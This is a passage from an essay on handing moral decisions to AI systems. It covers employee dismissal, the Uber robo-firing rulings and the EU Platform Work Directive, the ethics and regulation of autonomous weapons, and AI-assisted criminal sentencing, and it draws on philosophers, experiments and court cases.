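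All this counts against Camilla only if choosing whom to dismiss *should* be a moral action. Semler argues that it should, for the sake of both the employee and the manager.

### What the employee loses

Suppose the dismissed employee is Fabiana, and she believes the company should have dismissed her colleague instead. If the assistant chose her unfairly, he wronged her. An AI system can do "the wrong thing" only in looser senses. A robot vacuum cleaner does the wrong thing when it gets stuck halfway across a room or runs into a child, but it violates no duty because it has none. Similarly, a system that selected Fabiana unfairly would harm her without wronging her, as a lightning strike would, a comparison Semler takes from the philosopher Linda Eggert.

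A wronged person can restore her status by demanding an apology or compensation. Semler calls these demands the "moral toolkit", and victims of lightning don't have it. If the system chose Fabiana, she has no complaint about the choice itself, which Semler stresses is different from having no one to complain to.

This loss is smaller than it first appears. Semler has stipulated that the choice is correct and the reasons for it are good, so presumably the assistant would not have wronged Fabiana either. Semler says only that she could "entertain the possibility" that he had. So in this example, she loses the standing to make an accusation that would be false. That standing may still have some value, since she cannot know the accusation is false until someone has answered it, but much less than it would have for someone who had actually suffered an injustice.

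An opponent might add that Fabiana is better off if the system decides, because losing a job is worse when somebody has treated you unjustly. Semler responds by comparing her with an employee of a company that goes bankrupt. Everybody there loses their job, but nobody is wronged and everybody's rights are respected. Fabiana has a right to a fair decision, but by using the system Camilla ensures that the choice can neither violate nor respect that right. Semler thinks this trivialises the right. Similarly, people who never make promises never break one, but their friends miss out on something valuable.

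The analogy with promises shows that a benefit can be worth the risk of being wronged that comes with it. If you promise to meet a friend, she risks your breaking the promise, but she can book a train. It is less clear what Fabiana gains by risking unjust treatment from the assistant. Semler says she gains the chance to have her right respected, but an opponent can answer that a system that reliably chooses fairly already gives her everything the right was meant to protect. Semler therefore has to say what respect adds to a fair result. The most plausible addition is practical consideration, meaning that the assistant could treat what the job means to Fabiana as a reason to keep her, even if he still chose her for dismissal. The argument about standing therefore seems to depend on the value of consideration, and cannot replace an argument from that value.

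Another objection is that Camilla has wronged Fabiana. Semler again replies that this mislocates the wrong, since Fabiana could blame Camilla only for using an algorithm. Spreading the blame to the developers, or even to the system, would not help, because Fabiana still could not say that anyone wronged her by choosing her for dismissal.

The coin example makes this reply look doubtful. If Camilla flipped a coin and Fabiana lost, Fabiana would say that Camilla had dismissed her unfairly. She would hardly say that the coin had harmed her and that Camilla had only chosen a poor method. Semler suggests that "delegating" to a coin means committing to act on how it lands, and Camilla could use an AI system in the same way. Somebody at the company would still act by ending Fabiana's contract. If the dismissal was unjust, Fabiana can blame Camilla for it. But she can still object that no moral agent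 compared her claims with her colleague's before Camilla dismissed her. This complaint is narrower than the one Semler attributes to her, but it applies even when the system chooses correctly.

Actual employees may be worried about something else. "When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair" (David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People thought personnel decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human made the same decisions. They assumed that the algorithm left out context and qualities that are hard to measure, and so used less accurate information. Semler's example stipulates that the system already meets this demand for epistemic consideration. The experiments are evidence that employees distrust algorithms, but not that they value the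 opportunity to be wronged. They also predate language models that can read an entire personnel file.

### What the manager loses

Semler also thinks that Camilla harms herself by avoiding the decision. To show how, Semler imagines a world in which AI systems become so accurate that people let them make all their moral decisions, even though the systems are not moral agents. People then perform hardly any moral actions except setting up the systems. Semler calls this "Moral Shrinking" and thinks this world would be worse than ours even if people took full responsibility for everything their systems did, because moral action is valuable in itself.

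The number of moral decisions a person makes doesn't matter in itself, since making 101 promises is no better than making 100. But giving up important or difficult decisions shrinks a person's moral life more than giving up trivial ones. Semler uses this point to answer the objection that deciding to delegate is itself a moral decision. It usually is, but it tends to be easier than the decision it replaces.

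Using the system may also have practical drawbacks. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of *moral deskilling*, the loss of moral judgment through lack of practice. A manager who had used the system for ten years might be bad at choosing between two employees if it broke down. Semler adds that people who hand over their moral decisions lose touch with one another, much as they would if they stopped seeing friends.

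Companies have an incentive to encourage this. They can rewrite an executive's job to exclude personnel decisions, so that nobody neglects a duty by leaving those decisions to a system. Semler thinks some of these arrangements are *agency laundering*, Rubel, Castro and Pham's term for using a technology and its complexity to distance oneself from a decision and obscure one's responsibility for it.

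Considerations about the manager's moral life are weaker than those about the employee, at least as reasons against automating one dismissal. Camilla gets no more practice from asking her assistant than from using the system, and Semler accepts that these considerations may count against delegating moral decisions in general. If she asks her assistant, however, the assistant gets the practice, so someone at the company keeps the skill. But this benefits the managers, and Fabiana is unlikely to care whether her dismissal gave one of them practice. Vallor's warning is also a prediction about people, and it is unclear how much skill managers gain from dismissing employees, since most seldom have to do it.

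Experimental evidence supports a related worry, that people behave worse when they can pass a decision to an AI system. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and another person. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the decision, and it would then carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a code needed for the payment. Around 35% of participants involved it, even though this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave away significantly less money. Participants were more likely to involve ChatGPT if they cared more about others or thought it bore more of the responsibility. In a control condition, a plain computer program replaced ChatGPT under the same rules, so the experimenters could isolate the effect of the responsibility people attributed to the AI.

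Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may have differed from the rest. The more generous type of person was more likely to involve it, so the participants who did were not simply greedier. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that delegating made people feel less guilty about acting selfishly. If Semler is right that current AI systems cannot be responsible for anything, these participants eased their guilt by shifting some of the blame to a system that could not be responsible.

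Keeping a few dollars is very different from dismissing an employee, but the result casts doubt on Semler's stipulation that the same person loses their job whether Camilla asks the assistant or the system. A real manager who felt less responsible when using a system might be more willing to accept the dismissal of someone she would have been ashamed to choose herself, such as an employee on sick leave.

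### Low stakes and waivers

Semler makes an exception for low-stakes decisions, such as scheduling meetings, but only if delegating them does not significantly narrow the manager's own moral life. He also makes a possible exception for what John Danaher calls tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict so badly that every option leaves a moral stain, because it might sometimes be better to spare a person such a choice. Camilla's decision is plainly not low-stakes, and it is not tragic in this sense because it has a correct answer.

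Fabiana could also waive her objection, perhaps because she would be content with compensation for an unjustified dismissal. But when the choice is between two people, a waiver by one is not enough. If Fabiana wants the system to decide and her colleague wants the assistant to, Camilla cannot satisfy both, because a single comparison settles both cases. An employer could avoid this by writing the waiver into every contract, but people who need a job will accept most terms, so their signatures would be weak evidence that they did not mind.

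### The drivers and the risk team in Kraków

Camilla's example is imaginary, but companies that organise work through apps have for years used software to dismiss people. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The company dismisses a driver or courier by "deactivating" the person's account.

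On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. People often call these the "robo-firing" cases, although the Ola drivers were asking for data, including the "fraud probability score" that Ola calculated for them. The ruling on dismissal concerned four Uber drivers. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber had accused each driver of fraud, closed their accounts, and told them the decision was final. Three of the four messages gave no details of the alleged fraud.

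Uber argued that humans had made these decisions. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team in Kraków then examined the case. They were supposed to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings, and WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that both had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this argument, but the Court of Appeal did not. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court held Uber had failed to show that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. It therefore held that Uber had dismissed them by automated means alone, which the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts in Article 22.

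The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an in-person interview with the driver before closing the account. The court thought the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a human had really been involved.

The court looked for more than human sign-off, and its attention to whether anyone had heard the driver resembles the demand for consideration. But an interview about suspected fraud may only establish the facts. An interviewer could listen carefully, conclude that the driver had claimed for a trip that never happened, and close the account without asking whether one false claim justified taking away the driver's living. The driver would then have received epistemic consideration without practical consideration. A court would find it hard to test for practical consideration, because it would need to know what the interviewer treated as a reason.

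Involving a human can also leave a worker with fewer rights. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) notes that the court limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. The three drivers who had no hearing were entitled to information about how Uber had reached its decision, but the driver who had been interviewed was not. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered a company to provide such information even though its decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company can avoid the duty to explain by giving a person a real part in the decision, even if an algorithm still crucially influences it.

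Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, without any human involvement. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals and plans to appeal. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber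 also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number affects how much harm Uber did, but not whether each of those drivers had a claim to a human decision.

### A rule that a human must decide

The EU has since adopted a stricter rule for platform work. Under Article 10 of its Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The rule also covers other equally damaging decisions, and it protects self-employed people as well as employees.

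Article 10 applies regardless of how accurate the software is, so it would cover even a system as good as the one in Semler's example. It is stricter than Semler's position because it makes no exception for a worker who would rather have the machine decide. But it is also much narrower, since it applies only to digital labour platforms and would not help Fabiana if she worked for an ordinary company.

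The directive allows software to support a decision and doesn't specify how much a person must do to "take" it. Staff who oversee automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to overrule them, and are protected from dismissal for doing so. But a platform could still have its software propose deactivations and pay someone to approve one every thirty seconds. The Amsterdam ruling suggests that judges may not count this as a human decision, but the court was interpreting a different law. The directive's rule on explanations is harder to evade, because workers can demand an explanation for any decision that an automated system has taken *or supported*. A platform therefore can't avoid giving one by adding a human.

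Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few, including Sweden and Bulgaria, already complied with parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that in late November eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law. The European Commission can formally warn late countries and eventually take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

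Workers in those countries will have to wait, because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law adopts it. If an app cuts off a courier in Berlin this week, he can still rely on the GDPR, but he may first have to show that no human played a meaningful part in the decision.

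## Choosing whom to kill in war

The argument for a human decision-maker should be strongest in targeting, because an army cannot reinstate or compensate a man it has killed, as a company can an employee it wrongly dismissed. But war also makes the argument harder to state, because the law lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers who are asleep or running away, and who may have done nothing worse than put on a uniform. A person targeted on a battlefield therefore has little claim on the people deciding whether to kill him.

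An enemy soldier may still receive more consideration than the law requires. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once went to snipe at the enemy trenches. A man jumped up and ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature. The laws of war allowed Orwell to fire, but he gave the man practical consideration by treating something about him as a reason to let him live.

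An *autonomous weapon* can select a target and attack it without anyone approving the strike. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot chooses the targets remotely is not autonomous. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) also sets apart weapons such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire by itself while an operator stands by with a veto. The philosophical dispute is mainly about weapons that nobody supervises once they are running.

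### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One relies on the claim that nobody can codify moral judgment, and it would lapse if machines came to judge as well as people do. They designed the other to hold even then:

1. Whoever decides in war that someone should die must decide for the right reasons.
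2. An autonomous weapon does not act for reasons at all.
3. So there is a pro tanto reason against letting it decide who dies, however well it chooses.

The right reasons are roughly the facts that justify the killing, such as that the target is taking part in an unjust attack. *Just war theory*, the tradition of thought about when states may fight and how, has long required a state to go to war with the right intention. A state that drives an invader out of a neighbouring country only to seize the oilfields fails this test, even though the neighbour needed rescuing. In Premise 1, Purves and colleagues extend the requirement to each soldier's decisions in battle, and they cite Augustine and Aquinas, who cared about a soldier's state of mind when he killed.

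Premise 2 depends on what acting for a reason requires. Some philosophers say that a belief and a desire must cause the act, and others that the agent must take some fact to count in favour of acting. Purves and colleagues think a weapon meets neither condition because it has no mental states. Semler calls a machine's output behaviour and not action for the same reason. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to tell combatants from civilians, as soldiers do, and also interpret and respond to blame. It would be harder to say that such a robot acted for no reasons, but it might only be tracking approval, as Semler suspects of chatbots.

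Purves and colleagues support premise 1 with two imaginary soldiers. Both serve a country that is defending itself against invasion, and both obey the laws of war. The racist soldier hates the ethnic group most of the invaders belong to, and he joined the army for the chance to kill them. The sociopathic soldier hates nobody and takes no pleasure in killing. He likes following orders, and he fights well because he never sees the harm he does as a reason to hold back. Purves and colleagues expect readers to feel that something is wrong with sending either man to fight, even though neither kills anyone the law protects. If that feeling is right, they argue, the problem must be the men's reasons, and an army that objects to deploying the sociopath should also object to deploying the weapon.

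The racist soldier is a poor stand-in for a weapon, because he acts for a terrible reason and a weapon acts for no reason at all. His case shows at most that reasons matter. The sociopath is much more like a weapon, but readers may be uneasy about him because they don't believe the description. A real man like that might stop obeying the rules once his orders changed, or be a danger to his neighbours after the war. It is hard to tell how uneasy readers would still be if they were sure he would never do either.

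Real armies contain some sociopaths, and few people think this makes their wars unjust. Purves and colleagues answer that recruiters cannot easily screen them out, and that tolerating a few is very different from a policy of sending them to fight in large numbers. Buying a fleet of autonomous weapons is also a policy. Dombrovszki points out that armies want their weapons to resemble the sociopath in this respect, so that the machines will follow orders exactly. This explains why armies would accept the resemblance, but it doesn't answer the objection that they shouldn't.

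### Landmines, missiles and driverless cars

Defenders of the argument apply it only to weapons that choose their own targets. Missiles and bullets have no reasons for killing anyone either, and if the argument condemned them too, it would be an argument against nearly all modern warfare. The defenders reply that a person chooses the missile's target, so that person's reasons are the ones that count. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, gives the example of a missile officer on a submarine. He never sees the people he kills, but he can think about the fact that he is killing them, and he knows that an enemy could do the same to him and his fellow citizens.

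An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, so neither the mine nor the soldier who buried it picks out the victim. Purves and colleagues consider an improved mine with sensors that can tell a soldier from a farmer. They accept an objection to this mine that doesn't apply to the ordinary one, which is that it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons. But they think it could well be the better weapon overall, because it would spare the farmer.

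But if an army mines a road that only enemy soldiers use, both kinds of mine would kill the same people. The argument still favours the cruder mine, and it is hard to see what the dead soldiers gain from that. A defender could say that leaving who dies to chance, as any buried mine does, is at least as disrespectful as leaving it to a sensor. This seems more plausible, but it means that the improved mine is wrong because no person chooses who dies, rather than because a machine does.

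A driverless car may also have to make life-and-death choices, for example if its brakes fail and it can only swerve towards one pedestrian or another. Purves and colleagues reply that people build cars to travel safely and that a car would rarely face such a choice, while an autonomous weapon exists to make lethal choices and makes them all the time. Dombrovszki rejects both parts of this answer. On frequency, he thinks only accidental killings of non-combatants should count against the weapon, because combatants are legitimate targets. As for the weapon's purpose, he says an army fighting a just war deploys its weapons to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner, which is as good a purpose as getting to work.

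Dombrovszki's point about numbers misses the argument, which is about how an army may decide to kill a legitimate target. His point about purpose is better, but a car, unlike a lethal weapon, can work perfectly without ever killing anyone. Purves and colleagues don't need a sharp distinction between the two. They say that if the distinction fails, they are willing to set a high bar for every system that makes such decisions, including cars. Even then, they could accept driverless cars, because the lives saved could easily outweigh a pro tanto reason against using them.

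### A weapon that makes fewer mistakes

Skerker and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake that lead soldiers to kill the wrong people. A soldier makes an empirical mistake if he takes a camera for a gun. He makes a practical mistake if he sees the situation correctly but reacts too slowly, or is so tired that he misses and hits a bystander. He makes a moral mistake if he knows that an attack would kill thirty civilians but wrongly judges that destroying a minor bridge justifies it. Autonomous weapons could make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers, and so keep to the laws of war better overall, even if they were incapable of moral judgment.

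If an army clearing a town expects its soldiers to kill 50 civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons to kill 10, the reason against using the weapons would have to outweigh 40 lives, and few people would think that it does. Purves and colleagues agree that a large enough moral gain could outweigh the reason, but they hold that the reason would still exist. A complaint about the weapons' accuracy weakens as engineers improve them, but even weapons that never made a mistake would still act for no reasons.

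So the argument is most likely to change what an army should do when soldiers and weapons perform about equally well. Even then, the weapons usually have another advantage, since they spare the soldiers they replace. In 2010 Strawser, one of the three philosophers behind the objection, defended remotely piloted drones on the principle that a commander should not expose soldiers to lethal risks that do not help achieve a good aim. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws on this principle to argue for the opposite conclusion from Purves and colleagues.

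But the principle supports remotely piloted drones more clearly than autonomous weapons. A drone keeps the soldier out of danger and still lets a person choose the target. The safety of one's own troops therefore favours an autonomous weapon only where remote control won't work, perhaps because the enemy is jamming the signal or the battle is moving too fast for a pilot to follow. Where remote control does work and the two weapons are about equally accurate, the reason Purves and colleagues identify could decide between them.

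### Do a killer's reasons affect whether he may kill?

Many philosophers would reject premise 1. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought a bomber pilot should decide whether he may drop his bombs by asking what they will hit and whether the war is just, and that it would be absurd for him to examine his own intentions instead. T. M. Scanlon argued that intentions usually affect what an act reveals about the agent, not whether it is permissible. On this view, the racist soldier is a dreadful man, but his killings are permissible. It would also be permissible for a weapon to kill the same people for no reason, and the weapon, unlike the soldier, would not be dreadful.

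Purves and colleagues borrow an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum to show that an aim can change what an act is. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving them to her to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The example shows that aims affect how good an act is, but not that they affect whether it is permissible, because people are presumably free to give flowers out of spite.

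That may be enough for a weaker version of the argument. If killing for the right reasons is a better act than killing for none, a commander choosing between two equally effective ways of fighting has some reason to prefer the one in which the killing is done for the right reasons. This reason can be outweighed, so the argument doesn't require every killing without reasons to be impermissible. But the weaker the claim about intentions, the weaker the reason, and someone who agrees with Thomson may think it has no weight.

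Dombrovszki accepts that a just war requires right intentions but thinks that only politicians and commanders need them, because soldiers follow orders and the chain of command makes their superiors responsible. It would then be enough for the officer who launches the weapon to have good reasons for doing so. This fits an attack on a known target, such as a particular tank, better than one in which the weapon will search an area for hours, because the officer then has reasons to attack whoever turns up but no reason to kill any particular person. An infantryman in the same area would have to judge for himself whether the man in front of him was fighting or trying to surrender.

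Human soldiers can also act for the wrong reasons, and some kill out of hatred or revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that it is better to deploy weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Skerker and colleagues, who include two of the original three philosophers, have since made much the same point. They write that the objection "cuts both ways", and that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would count in favour of replacing them.

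Skerker and colleagues therefore propose a different objection, which depends on whether a combatant has the *capacity* to act for moral reasons, not on whether he uses it. In their account, soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by the other side and gain permission to attack it in return. This exchange is a model of what soldiers take on when they enlist, not an actual agreement. Soldiers can give up the right only to beings who can have duties, and having duties requires understanding what a human life is worth. Skerker and colleagues think people gain this understanding by caring about their own lives and knowing that they will die, and that no machine could gain it. In their view, a robot would be even less capable of this understanding than the sociopath, who at least values his own life.

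An officer who launches an autonomous weapon is then like an accountant who has permission to see a client's papers and sends them to another firm. The officer was permitted to attack the enemy, but not to delegate the attack to something that could never have had that permission. Skerker and colleagues apply the same argument to an army of children or trained dogs. A soldier full of hatred may still qualify for this permission if he is able to recognise his enemy's worth.

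Skerker and colleagues' account avoids the awkward comparison with real soldiers, but it depends on the *moral equality of combatants*, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill one another. Jeff McMahan and other critics reject the doctrine because they think soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have no right to kill anyone. Skerker and colleagues admit that their account is controversial, but say it explains why people find killer robots grotesque, whether or not the doctrine is true. That explanation wouldn't show that the feeling is justified. It is also unclear why the imaginary bargain has to exclude machines. If soldiers give up their rights partly because the rules of war benefit them, they might gladly accept a rule that let officers use a weapon that could notice a white flag better than any human.

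### Respect and dignity

In "War and Massacre" (1972), written during the Vietnam War, the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a different account of what enemies owe each other. He argued that hostility is a relationship between people. An attacker must aim at his victim because of something about the victim that warrants the attack, and must be able in principle to justify it to him. A soldier can tell the man he is shooting, "I am shooting you because you are a threat." He could not say that to a child he bombed to put pressure on her government. Nagel also condemned weapons such as napalm because they "attack the men, not the soldier," causing disfigurement that is not needed to stop a soldier from fighting.

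*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) applies this to autonomous weapons. Sparrow grants that the case for using them, at least in some restricted settings, is stronger than critics have usually admitted, but still thinks there is something wrong with using them. On this view, an attacker has to acknowledge the facts that make the target a combatant, and a robot cannot acknowledge anything. The officer who launched the robot cannot do so on its behalf either, because the robot itself chooses the target. In a basic sense, nobody has decided whether the target should live or die, which Sparrow calls profoundly disrespectful to the enemy.

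Skerker and colleagues argue that if the robot is only a complicated tool, it is unclear how it can come between the officer and the target when a rifle cannot. If it is enough of an agent to come between them, it may also be enough of an agent to acknowledge the enemy as a combatant. They say Sparrow recognizes this difficulty. They also note that Nagel was mainly concerned with why an attacker picks out a particular victim. A robot that attacked only people carrying weapons would satisfy that concern, and might do so more reliably than frightened soldiers in a crowded street.

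In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a related argument to the UN Human Rights Council. He argued that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people because they have neither morality nor mortality, and he called on states to suspend work on autonomous weapons. He later developed this into an argument about dignity, saying that a person targeted by a machine is reduced to data and has no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity.

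In The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls the dignity argument "almost bizarre", because combatants have never had a right to a dignified death. The philosophers Dieter Birnbacher and Deane-Peter Baker have criticised the argument by comparing autonomous weapons with the dangers soldiers already face. Someone killed by an artillery shell had no chance to appeal to the gunner, who may be miles away and know only a map reference. A bored or exhausted rifleman may kill with no more thought than a machine would. If these deaths don't violate anyone's dignity, the critics see no reason to think that being killed by an autonomous weapon does.

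The comparison with the shell seems right about the victim's experience. It also shows that Heyns's argument cannot be about a real chance of mercy, because much of modern warfare offers none. The indifferent rifleman is a less convincing example. People can criticise him for not thinking about the man he killed, because he could have done so, but they cannot criticise a machine for that. The dignity argument therefore depends on the difference between a being that fails to show respect and one that never could, which matters only if the victim has lost something by facing the machine.

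### Wronged or merely unlucky

Linda Eggert discusses this question in "Autonomised Harming" (2023), though mostly for innocent victims. Suppose that an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle and kills him. Like the system that chose Fabiana, the weapon has no duties to breach, so on the usual view it has not violated his rights. Often people will have wronged him, because an officer was reckless or a company skimped on testing. But Eggert asks what to say if everyone was careful and the weapon acted so independently that nobody's breach of duty led to the death.

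The comparison with lightning, which Semler borrows from her, would make the farmer merely unlucky. Eggert finds it inadequate because he had a right not to be killed, and breaching such a right normally creates claims to compensation. Thomson's view would avoid treating him as merely unlucky, because she held that even something that isn't a moral agent can violate a person's rights. McMahan objected that neither a falling boulder nor a charging tiger can be under a moral constraint, so neither can violate a right. Eggert doubts that anyone can answer this objection without inventing a new kind of agent that can breach duties but can't meaningfully fulfil them.

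Engineers could also build the weapon to behave as if it had duties. Eggert compares such a weapon to a person in a sealed room who looks up the answers to moral questions in a rulebook. The answers may be right, but she thinks that complying with a duty involves knowing that one has it. She doesn't settle on a solution, and concludes that neither "wronged" nor "unlucky" describes the farmer well.

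Even in wars fought without robots, the law allows an attack that will kill some civilians if the military gain is large enough. If the commander has judged this correctly, the victims' families may have nobody to accuse of breaching a duty, but they can at least say that a person weighed those lives and decided to go ahead. Eggert thinks this is important. She uses the term *moral receptiveness* for the ability to notice what matters morally, reason about it, and care about getting it right. She argues that some decisions ought to be difficult, and that people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgments only to agents who can want to do the right thing. Sorting the recycling doesn't require moral receptiveness, but she thinks decisions to sacrifice innocent people are among those most likely to.

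Eggert also raises a problem for anyone who relies too heavily on intentions. Many people think it worse to bomb civilians in order to terrify a population than to kill the same number as a side effect of destroying a weapons factory. If the difference lies in what the bomber intends, and a machine intends nothing, then terror bombing might not be wrong when a machine does it. Eggert suggests avoiding this absurd conclusion by focusing on the victims' rights, for example by programming weapons never to kill civilians. Purves and colleagues can also avoid it, since they think that a killing needs the right reasons and not just the absence of wrong ones. But the problem suggests that the argument should rest more on what the victims are owed than on the killer's state of mind.

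Like Purves and colleagues, Eggert thinks her considerations can be outweighed. She holds that, other things being equal, it is better if someone can answer for wrongful deaths. But she says it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more deaths so that someone could answer for them.

### What the rules require

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take precautions to protect them, whatever weapons they use. States have spent more than a decade discussing whether to add special rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

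The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to start negotiating firm rules at once. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

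In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), 163 states used the resolution to call for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution and the Geneva mandate are mainly about how states should make rules, and neither specifies how much a human must do before a weapon kills someone.

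The organisations that campaign for a treaty mostly ask for human control. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, as well as any that target people. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes the ICRC's statement after the conference, which urges states to keep humans in control of the use of force and never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. If a weapon reliably did what an officer expected and stopped when told to, the officer could satisfy a demand for control without thinking about the target's life at all.

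Both organisations' proposed bans on weapons that target people go further, because they would apply even to a perfectly predictable weapon. They therefore fit the arguments of Sparrow and Heyns better than they fit worries about malfunction. But they would not require the person who chose targets in the weapon's place to reason morally. The UN human rights office comes closest to addressing moral judgment, because it doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, such as whether an attack would do disproportionate harm. This doubt is about competence, so a good enough machine would remove it.

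The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require that judgment to be moral or specify what level is appropriate. A commander who carefully decides to release a weapon over a valley for two hours may have exercised all the judgment the directive requires without considering any of the people the weapon then kills.

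The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had sought assurances that the US government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government had refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A US appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

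## Sentencing a convicted person

A judge who sentences a burglar has read about his life, heard his lawyer and seen him in court, and the law requires her to treat him justly. A soldier, by contrast, usually knows nothing about the enemy he shoots and has few duties to him. If anyone has a claim to practical consideration, the burglar seems to. Sentencing also leaves room for it, because the law often sets only a range of punishments. Suppose a man of 24 broke into a neighbour's flat and stole a laptop, and the judge may either send him to prison for up to two years or give him a community sentence. His remorse, his earlier convictions and the baby his girlfriend is expecting may all affect her choice. Suppose also that experienced judges would agree on nine months in prison, and an AI system proposes the same.

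### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that the burglar would lose something if the system sentenced him, even though nine months is correct. In her view, recognition respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of the sentence. To do this, a judge must endorse nine months as the right sentence for this man, knowing what it will do to his life. A system can recommend a sentence, but Susienka thinks it can't take responsibility for applying it to him, and a judge who merely reads out the system's answer doesn't take responsibility either.

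Susienka distinguishes this from a responsibility gap, because everyone in the courtroom knows that sentencing the burglar is the judge's job. The problem is that the judge does not do it.

Susienka therefore ties the duty to roles. A doctor has duties of care to her own patients, and a judge has duties of justice and respect to the defendants in her courtroom. Autonomous weapons and driverless cars often have to act too quickly for a person to take back control, but a sentencing judge has time to think. Susienka also considers the objection that an AI court would treat everyone as equals by putting them all through the same process. She answers that the defendant needs the judge to recognise him as an equal, which treating everybody alike doesn't achieve.

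"Bearing the weight" could mean feeling it or only answering for it. Susienka seems to want both, since she writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". But a magistrate who passes thirty sentences in a morning may feel nothing after the twentieth. If she read every file with equal care, it would be odd to say she wronged only the last ten offenders. If answering for the sentence is enough, a judge could check the system's nine-month sentence against the file and adopt it as her own. Susienka doubts that many judges would overrule a system their court had brought in to save time, a prediction that research on human sign-off can test.

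Joel Feinberg's essay "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965) offers her some support. Feinberg argued that punishments, such as imprisonment, express condemnation, while mere penalties, such as parking tickets, do not. Few people mind if a camera issues a speeding fine. But if nine months in prison is partly a way of telling the burglar how badly he behaved, it seems that somebody must believe he behaved that badly. An opponent can reply that the legislature condemned burglary when it made burglary a crime. But the legislature did not judge how much blame this burglar deserves, which has to be decided at the sentencing hearing.

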